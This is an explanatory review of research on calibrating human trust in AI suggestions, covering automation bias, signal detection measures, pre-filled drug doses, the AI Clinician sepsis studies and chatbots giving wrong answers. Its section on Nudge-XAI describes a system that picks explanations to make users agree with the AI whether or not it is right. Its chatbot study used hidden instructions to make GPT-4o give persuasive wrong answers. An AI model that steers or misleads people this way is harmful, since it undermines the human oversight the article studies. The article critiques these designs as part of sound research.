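# Calibrating users' trust in AI suggestions

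## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Researchers who study how people work with machines call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Ideally, people would accept the good suggestions and catch the bad ones. When a hospital's software fills in an antibiotic dose, for example, the doctor can sign the order as it stands or spend a few minutes recalculating the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function. A lawyer with a list of citations from a chatbot faces much the same choice, as does a programmer whose coding assistant proposes a command. Nobody has time to check everything, and a person who did would gain little from the software.

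Calibrated trust matters because effective human oversight depends on it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 research review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, points out that policymakers and companies use such oversight as a defence against harm from AI systems. If the overseer approves a suggestion without checking it, people falsely believe that it has been checked or is safe. Many systems now also explain their suggestions, but it is far from obvious what one would have to show about an explanation before it could justify trust.

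### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, the user's willingness to depend on a system. Reliance is whether the user then accepts, changes or rejects a suggestion. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, distinguishes the two because workload, time and self-confidence also affect reliance. For example, an operator may lack the time to switch on a machine they trust, and a tired doctor may sign off on a suggestion from software they distrust.

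The vocabulary of calibrated trust comes from human-factors research, the study of how people operate machinery, including in cockpits and control rooms. Researchers in the field were already writing about well-calibrated trust in the 1980s, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026). In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course and aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

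Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for evidence oneself. In an influential 1999 experiment by psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues, eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that flagged events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students with only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

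In *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, students with an automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and students without it to about 84, so the aid helped overall. The aided students estimated its reliability at roughly 81%, when it was 94%, yet they followed most of its false instructions. This clearly shows that trust and reliance can differ, which is a reason to be wary of questionnaires. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much research for still asking people for one overall trust rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can do.

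In a follow-up experiment, Skitka told some students that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and added the word "Verify" to the display for half the participants. Neither measure reduced the number of false instructions they followed. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the average from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, so they still followed more than 40% of the false instructions.

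Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, find two explanations for the bias in the research. One is that people save effort by relying on the computer's message, or the lack of one, instead of checking for themselves. The other is that they overrate the machine and trust it over what they see. The paper therefore separates a weak form of the bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows about it and defers anyway. A clearer display might cure the weak form without affecting the strong one. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it misleads people about causes and points them to training and procedures, which do not address every cause. The objection is fair, so it is safest to use the term only to mean that someone accepted a wrong suggestion, whatever the reason.

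### Four outcomes and two rates

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Let H be the share of right suggestions that the user accepts, and F the share of wrong ones they accept. Then F is the rate of over-reliance and 1 − H is the rate of under-reliance. Discrimination is the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and a user who does this well has a high H and a low F.

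*Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how well a person tells right suggestions from wrong ones. It uses signal detection theory, a set of tools from psychology for measuring how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the proportions of right and wrong suggestions the person accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often has a d′ of zero. A separate quantity, the criterion, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is lower for people who accept suggestions more readily, whether right or wrong.

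Suppose a user receives 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right, and accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The employer then puts up a banner warning that AI makes mistakes, and the user becomes more cautious. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the employer instead uses something better, a cue that picks out errors.

| | Before the warning | After the warning | With a cue that picks out errors |
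|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 73 | 88 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 1.06 | 2.12 |

The banner reduced over-reliance from 12 cases to 7, but the user also rejected 12 more right suggestions and is no better at spotting errors than before. Only the criterion moved, from −0.77 to −0.14. An evaluator who counted only over-reliance would call the banner a success. In this example, the extra caution is worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the banner made the overall outcome worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that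 is too strict.

Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of calibrated trust. A user who accepted all 100 suggestions without reading them would make 80 correct decisions, the same score as before the warning.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a similar effect in real people. In the experiment, 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either unaided or with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The criterion here is how much evidence a person wants before saying that the theme is present. Compared with the unaided group, plain recommendations lowered it by 0.19 and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither accuracy nor discrimination differed significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only performance would have missed this shift. People who knew more about the task discriminated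 better, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The size of the shift may be quite different for a radiologist than for people solving word puzzles.

Researchers have often used cruder measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement is a weak measure of reliance, because a person who would have given the same answer alone agrees without relying on the AI. In 20 of the 22 studies, the experimenters addressed this by recording the participant's own answer before showing the advice. They could then count how often people who started wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started right kept their answer despite bad advice. For numerical answers, researchers can also use weight of advice, which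 measures how far a person moves towards the suggested number. Asking for an answer first is sensible, but it doesn't match the doctor's situation well, because she sees a dose in the box before she has thought of one. Twenty of the studies also used novices.

### When checking pays

A check costs something, so the sensible amount of checking is less than all of it. A check pays when

**p × s × L > C**

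where p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, s is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an error takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to fix later. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes on average and is well worth making. At an error rate of 0.5%, the average saving is only 2.4 minutes, so the check takes more time than it saves.

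Now suppose an error wastes 20,000 minutes but the system is wrong only once in a thousand suggestions. Each check then saves 16 minutes on average, more than three times as long as it takes, so the doctor should check. But if she makes 20 such checks a day, she will meet an error only about once in 50 working days and spend some 80 hours in between confirming correct numbers, so almost every check will look like wasted time.

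The problem gets worse because s is not constant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying highly accurate output can take more effort as errors become rarer. If the doctor's chance of noticing the error drops from 80% to 20%, the average saving falls to four minutes, which no longer justifies the time spent checking, even though the software and the danger to the patient are unchanged.

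C comes out of the doctor's own time, while L falls mostly on the patient. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when programmers skim an AI agent's changes because the consequence of a missed defect feels remote, their shallow review is rational, even if they mean to be careful. Experiments suggest that people do weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people solving mazes alongside a simulated AI. Over-reliance fell when a correct answer earned more money, and when the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check.

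A user can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this as a search in which finding an existing defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and letting it through loses 600 minutes. Checking is worth starting only if the error rate exceeds 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. In this model, a user should spend around 12 minutes checking a draft when the error rate is 10%, and under a minute when it is 1%.

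All of this assumes that the user knows the error rate. Suppose the system errs often enough to need substantial checking, but the user believes it is ten times more reliable than it is. In Lijo's model, that user saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A user who is ten times too suspicious loses only about seven minutes. The error rate is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, a user would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors, and probably very few users have audited that many. These figures come from a model that Lijo tested on AI reviewers, so it is still unclear how closely people follow the curve.

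### Nudges and explanations

Designers can change how people respond to a suggestion without changing the suggestion. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, without removing the others. The pre-filled dose is a nudge because the doctor can still type any number, but accepting the one already there takes only a click and less thought than changing it. However, pre-filling makes a dose easier to accept whether it is right or wrong, and by itself doesn't help her tell which it is.

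An explanation might give that help, depending on what sort it is. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. If a note beside the dose reads "reduced because of impaired kidney function", a doctor whose patient has weak kidneys will accept it, even if the software did not use the kidney result and just copied the ward's usual dose. A faithful explanation gives the actual basis for the model's output. If the software had copied the dose, a faithful note would read "copied from the ward's usual dose". This is less impressive but more useful, because it alerts the doctor that the kidney result was not used.

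To find out whether the note is faithful, somebody has to test the system, for instance by changing the kidney result to see whether the dose changes. Reading the note more carefully will not reveal this, and neither will asking whether readers find it convincing. Passi and colleagues describe research in which people found explanations convincing even when these contained contradictions and fabrications, and their accuracy dropped substantially. A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong answer, since a model can arrive at a bad dose for a bad reason and report that reason accurately, but the doctor can then inspect the reason and reject it.

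### The dispute over calibration as a goal

Some researchers think calibrating trust is the wrong goal, partly because of how it is measured. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that studies have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. That number can rise because the system improved, but also because the layout changed or the users got tired. It describes users' behavior, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. A definition quoted in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026) makes trustworthiness depend on having sufficient evidence for what the system's makers claim, and users accepting its suggestions adds nothing to that evidence. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences,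 adds that no ground truth exists for a system's "objective" trustworthiness. Researchers can measure an error rate on a defined task, but there may be no measure of general trustworthiness to calibrate trust against.

Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration presupposes a known right answer, stable goals and a fixed list of options, and many real decisions lack all of these. In their example, a hiker at a fork in fog, with a storm coming, asks an AI tool for the way. It recommends the left path as the shorter one, which is true. The hiker follows it, but there are no trees for shelter, and he slips in the rain and injures his head. His trust was perfectly calibrated on the question of distance, but he needed to ask whether to set off at all. Calibration is even harder to apply to chatbots because, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and mitigating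 overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, their answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

Benk and Sokol argue that better mathematics alone is not enough, because a framework with explicit utilities and an optimal benchmark works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. They seem right about career advice or a choice of treatment that depends on what the patient values. However, they do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they accept calibration for well-defined problems. Catching a tenfold overdose or a command that deletes the wrong directory is a well-defined problem.

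The two-by-two table is a harsh measure for users who face a question with a right answer but cannot judge the output at all. Passi and colleagues quote an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI has acted sensibly, but this still counts as over-reliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. The alternative is to grade the user's strategy, treating deference as appropriate wherever the system can be expected to do better than the person.

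Grading the strategy is fairer to the user, but it removes the reason to ask for her approval. If she cannot recognise an error, s in the checking rule is zero, and her check is not worthwhile however large the loss. She can only base her trust on the system's record, which somebody else has to establish by auditing its output against known answers. If a hospital's doctors cannot recognise a wrong dose, the hospital would do better to audit a sample of doses than to ask for a second signature.

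## Suggested and pre-filled drug doses in hospitals

Hospital software can show a recommended dose beside the order form or pre-fill the dose in the form itself. With a recommendation beside the form, the doctor still has to enter a dose herself, but she can order a pre-filled dose without choosing it.

Changing a pre-filled number takes little effort for one order, but the effort adds up for a surgeon writing several between operations. Doctors may also read the number as advice, assuming someone competent chose it. Even a doctor who rejects the number may be influenced by anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first number they see. For example, a doctor who would have written 15 tablets on a blank form might see 30, decide that is too many, and write 20.

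Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, interviewed 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons whose hospital had cut the default number of opioid doses after a tonsillectomy from 30 to 12. The hospital had deliberately not announced the change, and none of the 16 had noticed it, including the ten who had written prescriptions for 12 doses. Residents said that nobody hurrying between cases would override the default, and that they assumed it was the right amount because "We're very hardwired to believe Epic", the records software. Several surgeons who had prescribed 12 doses thought the new default had not affected them. A senior surgeon conceded that it had, but "not with my knowledge". Prescription records are better evidence of the default's effect than these interviews, because people can hardly report an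 influence they did not notice.

### Default pill counts

The best evidence on pre-filled numbers comes from opioid prescriptions, where no AI was involved and the default was a fixed number that appeared for every patient.

Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied a health system of seven hospitals that cut its default opioid prescription after surgery from 30 pills to 12. In the next three months, surgeons prescribed fewer opioids and patients did not need more refills. In *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*, Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues (2024) followed the same hospitals until the end of 2021, covering 191,379 operations. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021, and the share of patients who got a refill within 90 days stayed between 18% and 20%.

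The default may not account for all of that fall. The follow-up begins in the month of the change, so it has no earlier prescriptions to compare with, and it includes no hospitals that kept the old default. Doctors were becoming warier of opioids anyway, and the number of opioid prescriptions in Connecticut fell by 20% over the same years. Even in 2021, only 24% of the prescriptions matched the default in strength.

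Studies with a comparison group give a firmer estimate. *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) reports the 237-patient tonsillectomy trial behind the interviews. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by about 45 percentage points. The number of doses prescribed fell by 29%, and patients reported no worse pain control. A larger randomised trial, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, tested a default of 10 tablets on 490 prescribers at 36 sites and found only a modest reduction in the first prescription. The total opioid prescribed over the next 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups.

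Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) reports that researchers in two emergency departments varied the default number of tablets in opioid prescriptions without telling the staff. Across 4,320 prescriptions by 104 staff, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the prescription. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount Prescribed Opioids* gives 0.08, from a model that also adjusted for other factors. Raising the default by ten tablets would add about one or two tablets to the average prescription. An average effect of 0.19 could arise in two ways. About one prescriber in five might accept the default while the rest ignore it, which would be inertia or deference, or every prescriber might move about a fifth of the way towards it, which would be anchoring.

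A hospital can also leave the quantity field blank. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (2026) describes a hospital that removed its default of 20 tablets, so prescribers had to choose a number. The average prescription shrank by 15%, which meant about 3,200 fewer tablets over four months. Surgical residents showed no significant change, perhaps because they were used to writing 20.

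The default pill count changed what doctors prescribed even though it contained no information about the patient. A pre-filled AI dose would probably also influence doctors somewhat, regardless of how good the AI is. An AI dose may also be harder to resist than a fixed one. A surgeon can learn that 30 tablets is always too many after a tonsillectomy, but she can't learn a similar rule for a number that changes with every patient.

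### The AI Clinician

The best-studied AI system for suggesting doses is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London developed for patients with sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Giving far too much or too little of either can kill the patient, but nobody knows the best dose for an individual. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) points out that some strategies lead to fewer deaths on average, although a doctor at the bedside can't necessarily tell which decision is better.

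The system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in the United States, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). The system's developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups by measurements such as vital signs and blood results. They also divided the doses of both drugs into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations. For each group, the system uses past outcomes to estimate how well patients would do on each combination, taking later treatment into account, and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

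Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that its system, the AI Clinician, had matched or beaten the human doctors' decision 98% of the time. This was an estimate from old records, since no patient had been on the AI's doses. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) explains how such estimates work. The records don't show what would have happened on a different dose, so researchers average the outcomes of past patients and give more weight to those whose doctors happened to do what the model would have recommended. Critics of the AI Clinician argue that this weighting can introduce bias, and that the system's recommendations often depart from what bedside doctors understand about sepsis.

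This makes over-reliance hard to measure, because nobody can say which suggestions are wrong. Researchers have instead measured how much a suggestion changes the dose, or tested suggestions so extreme that specialists agree they are dangerous.

### How far a suggestion moves the dose

Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer and asked them to choose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. The first four cases were for practice. In the other twelve, the doctors saw one of these:

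- the patient's data alone
- the data and the doses other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI Clinician's suggestion
- the data, the suggestion and an explanation of it

Every doctor worked under all four conditions with different patients, and the researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

| Shown in addition to the patient's data | Average difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
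|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestion clearly affected the doses, and adding an explanation did not increase the effect. The size of the effect is harder to judge because these averages ignore direction. They would be above zero even if the suggestion had no influence, since two groups of doctors never agree exactly. Much of the 70 mL average for other doctors' doses may be this kind of variation. If so, the AI moved the fluid dose by rather less than 90 mL.

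The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their state. This partly explains why the system put the patient in that state, but not why the suggested dose is the best one for patients in it, so a doctor could accept the whole list and still have no reason to prefer the AI's dose to her own. (One criterion in US rules on clinical decision software is whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, and this list would not help her much with that.) Some of the doctors also said that the measurements made little physiological sense.

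Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations about two out of five for usefulness. Those who found them more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely, and enthusiasm for AI did not predict how closely a doctor followed the AI either. A hospital choosing software would therefore learn little about its effect on prescribing by asking doctors which explanations they like.

If doctors commit to a dose before they see the AI's, researchers can calculate the weight of advice for each decision:

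**weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (suggested dose − initial dose)**

Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves from her planned dose toward the suggested one, from 0 if she ignores the suggestion to 1 if she adopts it. If she plans to give 100 mL of fluid an hour, sees a suggestion of 200 and settles on 140, she has moved 40 mL of the 100 mL difference, so her weight of advice is 0.4.

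| Initial dose | Suggested dose | Final dose | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 140 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 500 | 140 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 60 | −0.4 |

In the first two rows the patient gets the same extra 40 mL, although the weight of advice in the second is a quarter of that in the first. So when the suggestion is extreme, a low weight can hide a substantial change in treatment. In the last row the doctor reacts against the suggestion. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues list a version of the formula that ignores minus signs. It would score this doctor at 0.4, the same as the one who moved towards the AI's suggestion.

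With a pre-filled dose there is no initial dose to put into the formula, so researchers have to compare groups of doctors who saw different defaults, as they did in the emergency departments. If each prescriber chooses a weighted average of their own number and the default, an extra tablet in the default raises the prescription by a fraction of a tablet equal to the weight they give the default. The increase of 0.19 tablets per extra default tablet is therefore in effect an average weight of advice. On this assumption, a fixed default set without information about the patient has a weight between 0.08 and 0.19.

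### Stopping unsafe doses

The most encouraging evidence comes from a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to treat six patients each. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctors examined the patient and stated the doses they would give. They then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation and stated their doses again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its dose automatically. The researchers had made up all the recommendations, and two of the six that each doctor saw were unsafe.

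Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe dose recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If stopping counts as rejection, that gives a d′ of about 1.5, so these doctors were not approving doses blindly.

Festor and colleagues also report that doctors responded to 92% of unsafe recommendations by stopping them or asking for a senior colleague's opinion. Their summary compares this with the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped, but the 29% leaves out requests for a second opinion, which doctors made after 36% of safe recommendations. Depending on how far these cases overlap, doctors stopped or referred between 36% and 65% of the safe recommendations. It is fairer to compare only the recommendations that doctors stopped, which were 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones.

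The doctors' own prescriptions are less reassuring. They changed at least one dose in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's recommendation. Fluid doses shifted by an average of 80 mL an hour after safe recommendations and 40 after unsafe ones, but vasopressor doses shifted by 0.01 and 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, respectively. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A doctor can apparently refuse to let the AI give a dangerous dose and still let that dose influence her own prescription. The doctors most influenced by unsafe recommendations also tended to ask for senior help, which would limit the harm wherever a senior doctor is available.

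In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. These attempts rarely worked, but they persuaded two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe dose to let it through.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses for 19 of the doctors. They counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a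 real difference.

The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after an unsafe recommendation. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors weren't trying to work out what was wrong with it. They may be right, but the doctors had examined the patient only a few minutes earlier and perhaps didn't need to look again. The simplest interpretation is that they recognised a dangerous dose from the number alone. If so, the explanations did little to protect the patient, even though the doctors rated their usefulness 3.2 out of 4 on average. The doctors' ratings of the four kinds of explanation were also unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

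### Moderately wrong doses

The experiment made an AI system's dangerous doses easier for doctors to catch than they would be on a ward, because the unsafe doses were extreme. One was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues warn that this choice could overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice.

A smaller error would be much harder to spot. In the eye-tracking group, the doctors' own initial fluid doses differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 mL an hour, so a suggestion that was 150 mL too high would look like something a colleague might well prescribe. Software could also catch many of the extreme doses by refusing any value outside fixed limits, which means human judgement is most needed for the smaller errors that the experiment did not include.

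The doctors had also committed to their own dose before they saw the AI's, which made any large discrepancy obvious. Some designers recommend this sequence as a remedy for over-reliance, but pre-filling the box reverses it by showing the AI's dose first. The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would stop the AI, which strongly suggested that it might need stopping. On a ward nobody asks this, and an order goes through unless the doctor herself thinks to question it. The doctors in the study were also under no time pressure.

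Unsafe doses were also far more common in the experiment, at one recommendation in three, than they would be in any system a hospital would be willing to use. Suppose the rate on a ward were one in a hundred, and doctors still stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe doses and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so about 97% of the doses they stopped would be safe. Doctors would probably not go on stopping so many safe doses for long. As they accepted more of the AI's doses, they would presumably let more of the unsafe ones through as well.

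None of these studies tested a pre-filled AI dose that was moderately wrong. The default studies suggest that such a dose would shift prescriptions towards it, and nothing in the simulation suggests that doctors would catch 83% of these errors. It is hard to say how many they would catch, but researchers could test this with a drug that has a known correct dose. They would pre-fill a dose 50% too high for some doctors, leave the box blank for others, and count how often the wrong dose reached the patient.

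For sepsis, even that experiment would be impossible, because there is no known correct dose to compare with. A doctor's approval of the AI Clinician's dose means only that the dose did not look absurd to her. A hospital that treated her approval as proof that the dose was right would be falsely reassured.

There is little evidence from real wards for this system. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it first in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty, and to show them to clinicians later. A second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants. It was a feasibility study to prepare for a randomised trial of whether the system improves patients' outcomes. Imperial last updated the registry entry in February 2023, when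 it expected the study to finish that June, and the registry now lists the study's status as unknown. A 2026 review of sepsis treatment, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still includes prospective evaluation in its list of what such systems need before hospitals deploy them.

### Taking part of a suggestion

Sivaraman and colleagues found that doctors' decisions are more complicated than the responses described so far, in which a doctor accepted a suggestion, rejected it or moved some way towards it. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients on a computer, three of them with recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose cases in which the model disagreed with what most doctors had done.

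Some clinicians ignored the AI throughout, and some relied on at least part of its recommendation every time. Others considered each recommendation and accepted or rejected it as a whole. The rest "negotiated", the paper's term for deciding which parts to follow, adjust or delay. For example, a clinician might give the extra fluid immediately but wait to see how the patient responded before starting a vasopressor.

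This seems like sensible medicine, and in many ways it shows more engagement than clicking "accept", but following part of the advice may not bring part of the benefit, because the AI Clinician rates combinations of doses. If it recommends more fluid together with less vasopressor, and the doctor gives the extra fluid but leaves the vasopressor as it was, she has chosen a different combination, which the model may rate below both its own recommendation and her original plan. The model's estimates also assume that later doses will follow its policy. Sivaraman and colleagues say that the effect on treatment is undetermined.

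Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and raised their opinion of the AI's usefulness, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it. Nagendran and colleagues had also found that explanations did not increase the AI's influence on doses. In Sivaraman's study, each patient came with a different version of the display, always in the same order, so practice may explain some of the extra confidence. Higher confidence without better decisions is still a bad sign, because a more confident doctor has less reason to ask a colleague.

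### Steering users with explanations

If ordinary explanations do not change what people do, a designer could choose explanations that will. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes such systems, called Nudge-XAI (XAI stands for explainable AI). Fukuchi and Yamada tested the idea on stock trading, but it would work the same way with drug doses.

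The system has two models. One determines the AI's preferred decision. The other, trained on records of earlier users, predicts what a person will decide after seeing a given set of explanations. The system uses the second model to compare possible presentations, then selects the one that is predicted to bring the person's decision closest to the AI's. It may leave out an explanation or emphasise one that is predicted to persuade the person. In the experiment, a small robot emphasised explanations by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up the rims of its eyes.

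Participants traded with a million virtual yen over 45 simulated days. The AI's own strategy would have earned 90,000 yen. Fukuchi and Yamada afterwards sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they had traded:

| Group | Participants | Behaviour | Rank by final assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | Followed the AI closely | 1 |
| Cautious | 10 | Traded little and followed the AI only at times | 2 |
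| Delayed | 14 | Followed the AI but were slow to sell | 3 |
| Contrarian | 11 | Traded against the AI in the first half | 4 |

Following part of a strategy can turn out worse than mostly ignoring it. The Delayed group, for example, followed the AI more closely than the Cautious group but did worse, because they were still holding shares after the AI had sold.

Fukuchi and Yamada argue that nudging can lead people to better decisions while leaving them free to disagree, and the people who followed the nudges did make the most money. They also reasonably point out that a system may have more explanations than anyone can read, and that showing them all can overload people and make their decisions worse. Somebody has to choose which to show, so it may be better to choose with the user's decision in mind.

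The evidence that users kept their freedom is weaker. Fukuchi and Yamada infer it from the variety of behaviour across the four groups, but they had set the sorting method to produce four groups, and people differ in how they trade whether or not they have a robot. The analysis also doesn't compare these participants with people who saw the explanations without added emphasis.

A more serious problem is that the system chooses explanations by how likely they are to make the doctor agree, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI recommended a dangerous dose, the system would still choose the explanation most likely to persuade her to accept it. Even if each explanation were faithful, the selection would mislead her. She would also lose a useful warning sign, since a weak explanation is one of the few things that might make her recheck a bad dose.

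Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the AI performs badly. They suggest testing this by deliberately making the AI less reliable, which would be the right experiment. They also propose stronger nudges for hesitant users when a decision is urgent, which in a hospital would mean putting the most pressure on doctors when they have the least time to check.

The tonsillectomy default was also a nudge, but it is much easier to defend. The hospital chose 12 doses based on how many its patients had taken, and it checked whether patients were in more pain after the change. Many of the surgeons supported the change more strongly once they heard about the data. They could also still judge a patient's needs for themselves, because the nudge changed only the pre-filled number, not the information they would use to check it. Nobody has comparable data for the AI Clinician,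 so a hospital that nudged its doctors towards the system's doses could not yet tell them that patients do better on those doses.

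## Chatbots that give wrong answers, and users who question them

A chatbot gives reasons for its answer, and more if the user asks, whereas a pre-filled dose is only a number. These reasons could make errors easier to catch, since a wrong answer usually depends on a faulty argument. But users who don't know the answer may not recognise the fault either, and a fluent but faulty argument can make them more confident in a wrong answer.

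### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot to hand

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles and let them ask a chatbot for help. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

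The chatbot was ChatGPT, running GPT-4o inside the survey page. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in both cases. Participants could question it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed their own answers. Three experiments with 1,372 people produced 9,593 answers.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot.

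| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (15 in the paper's abstract). People opened the chat for only about half of the puzzles, so the effect was presumably larger when they consulted it.

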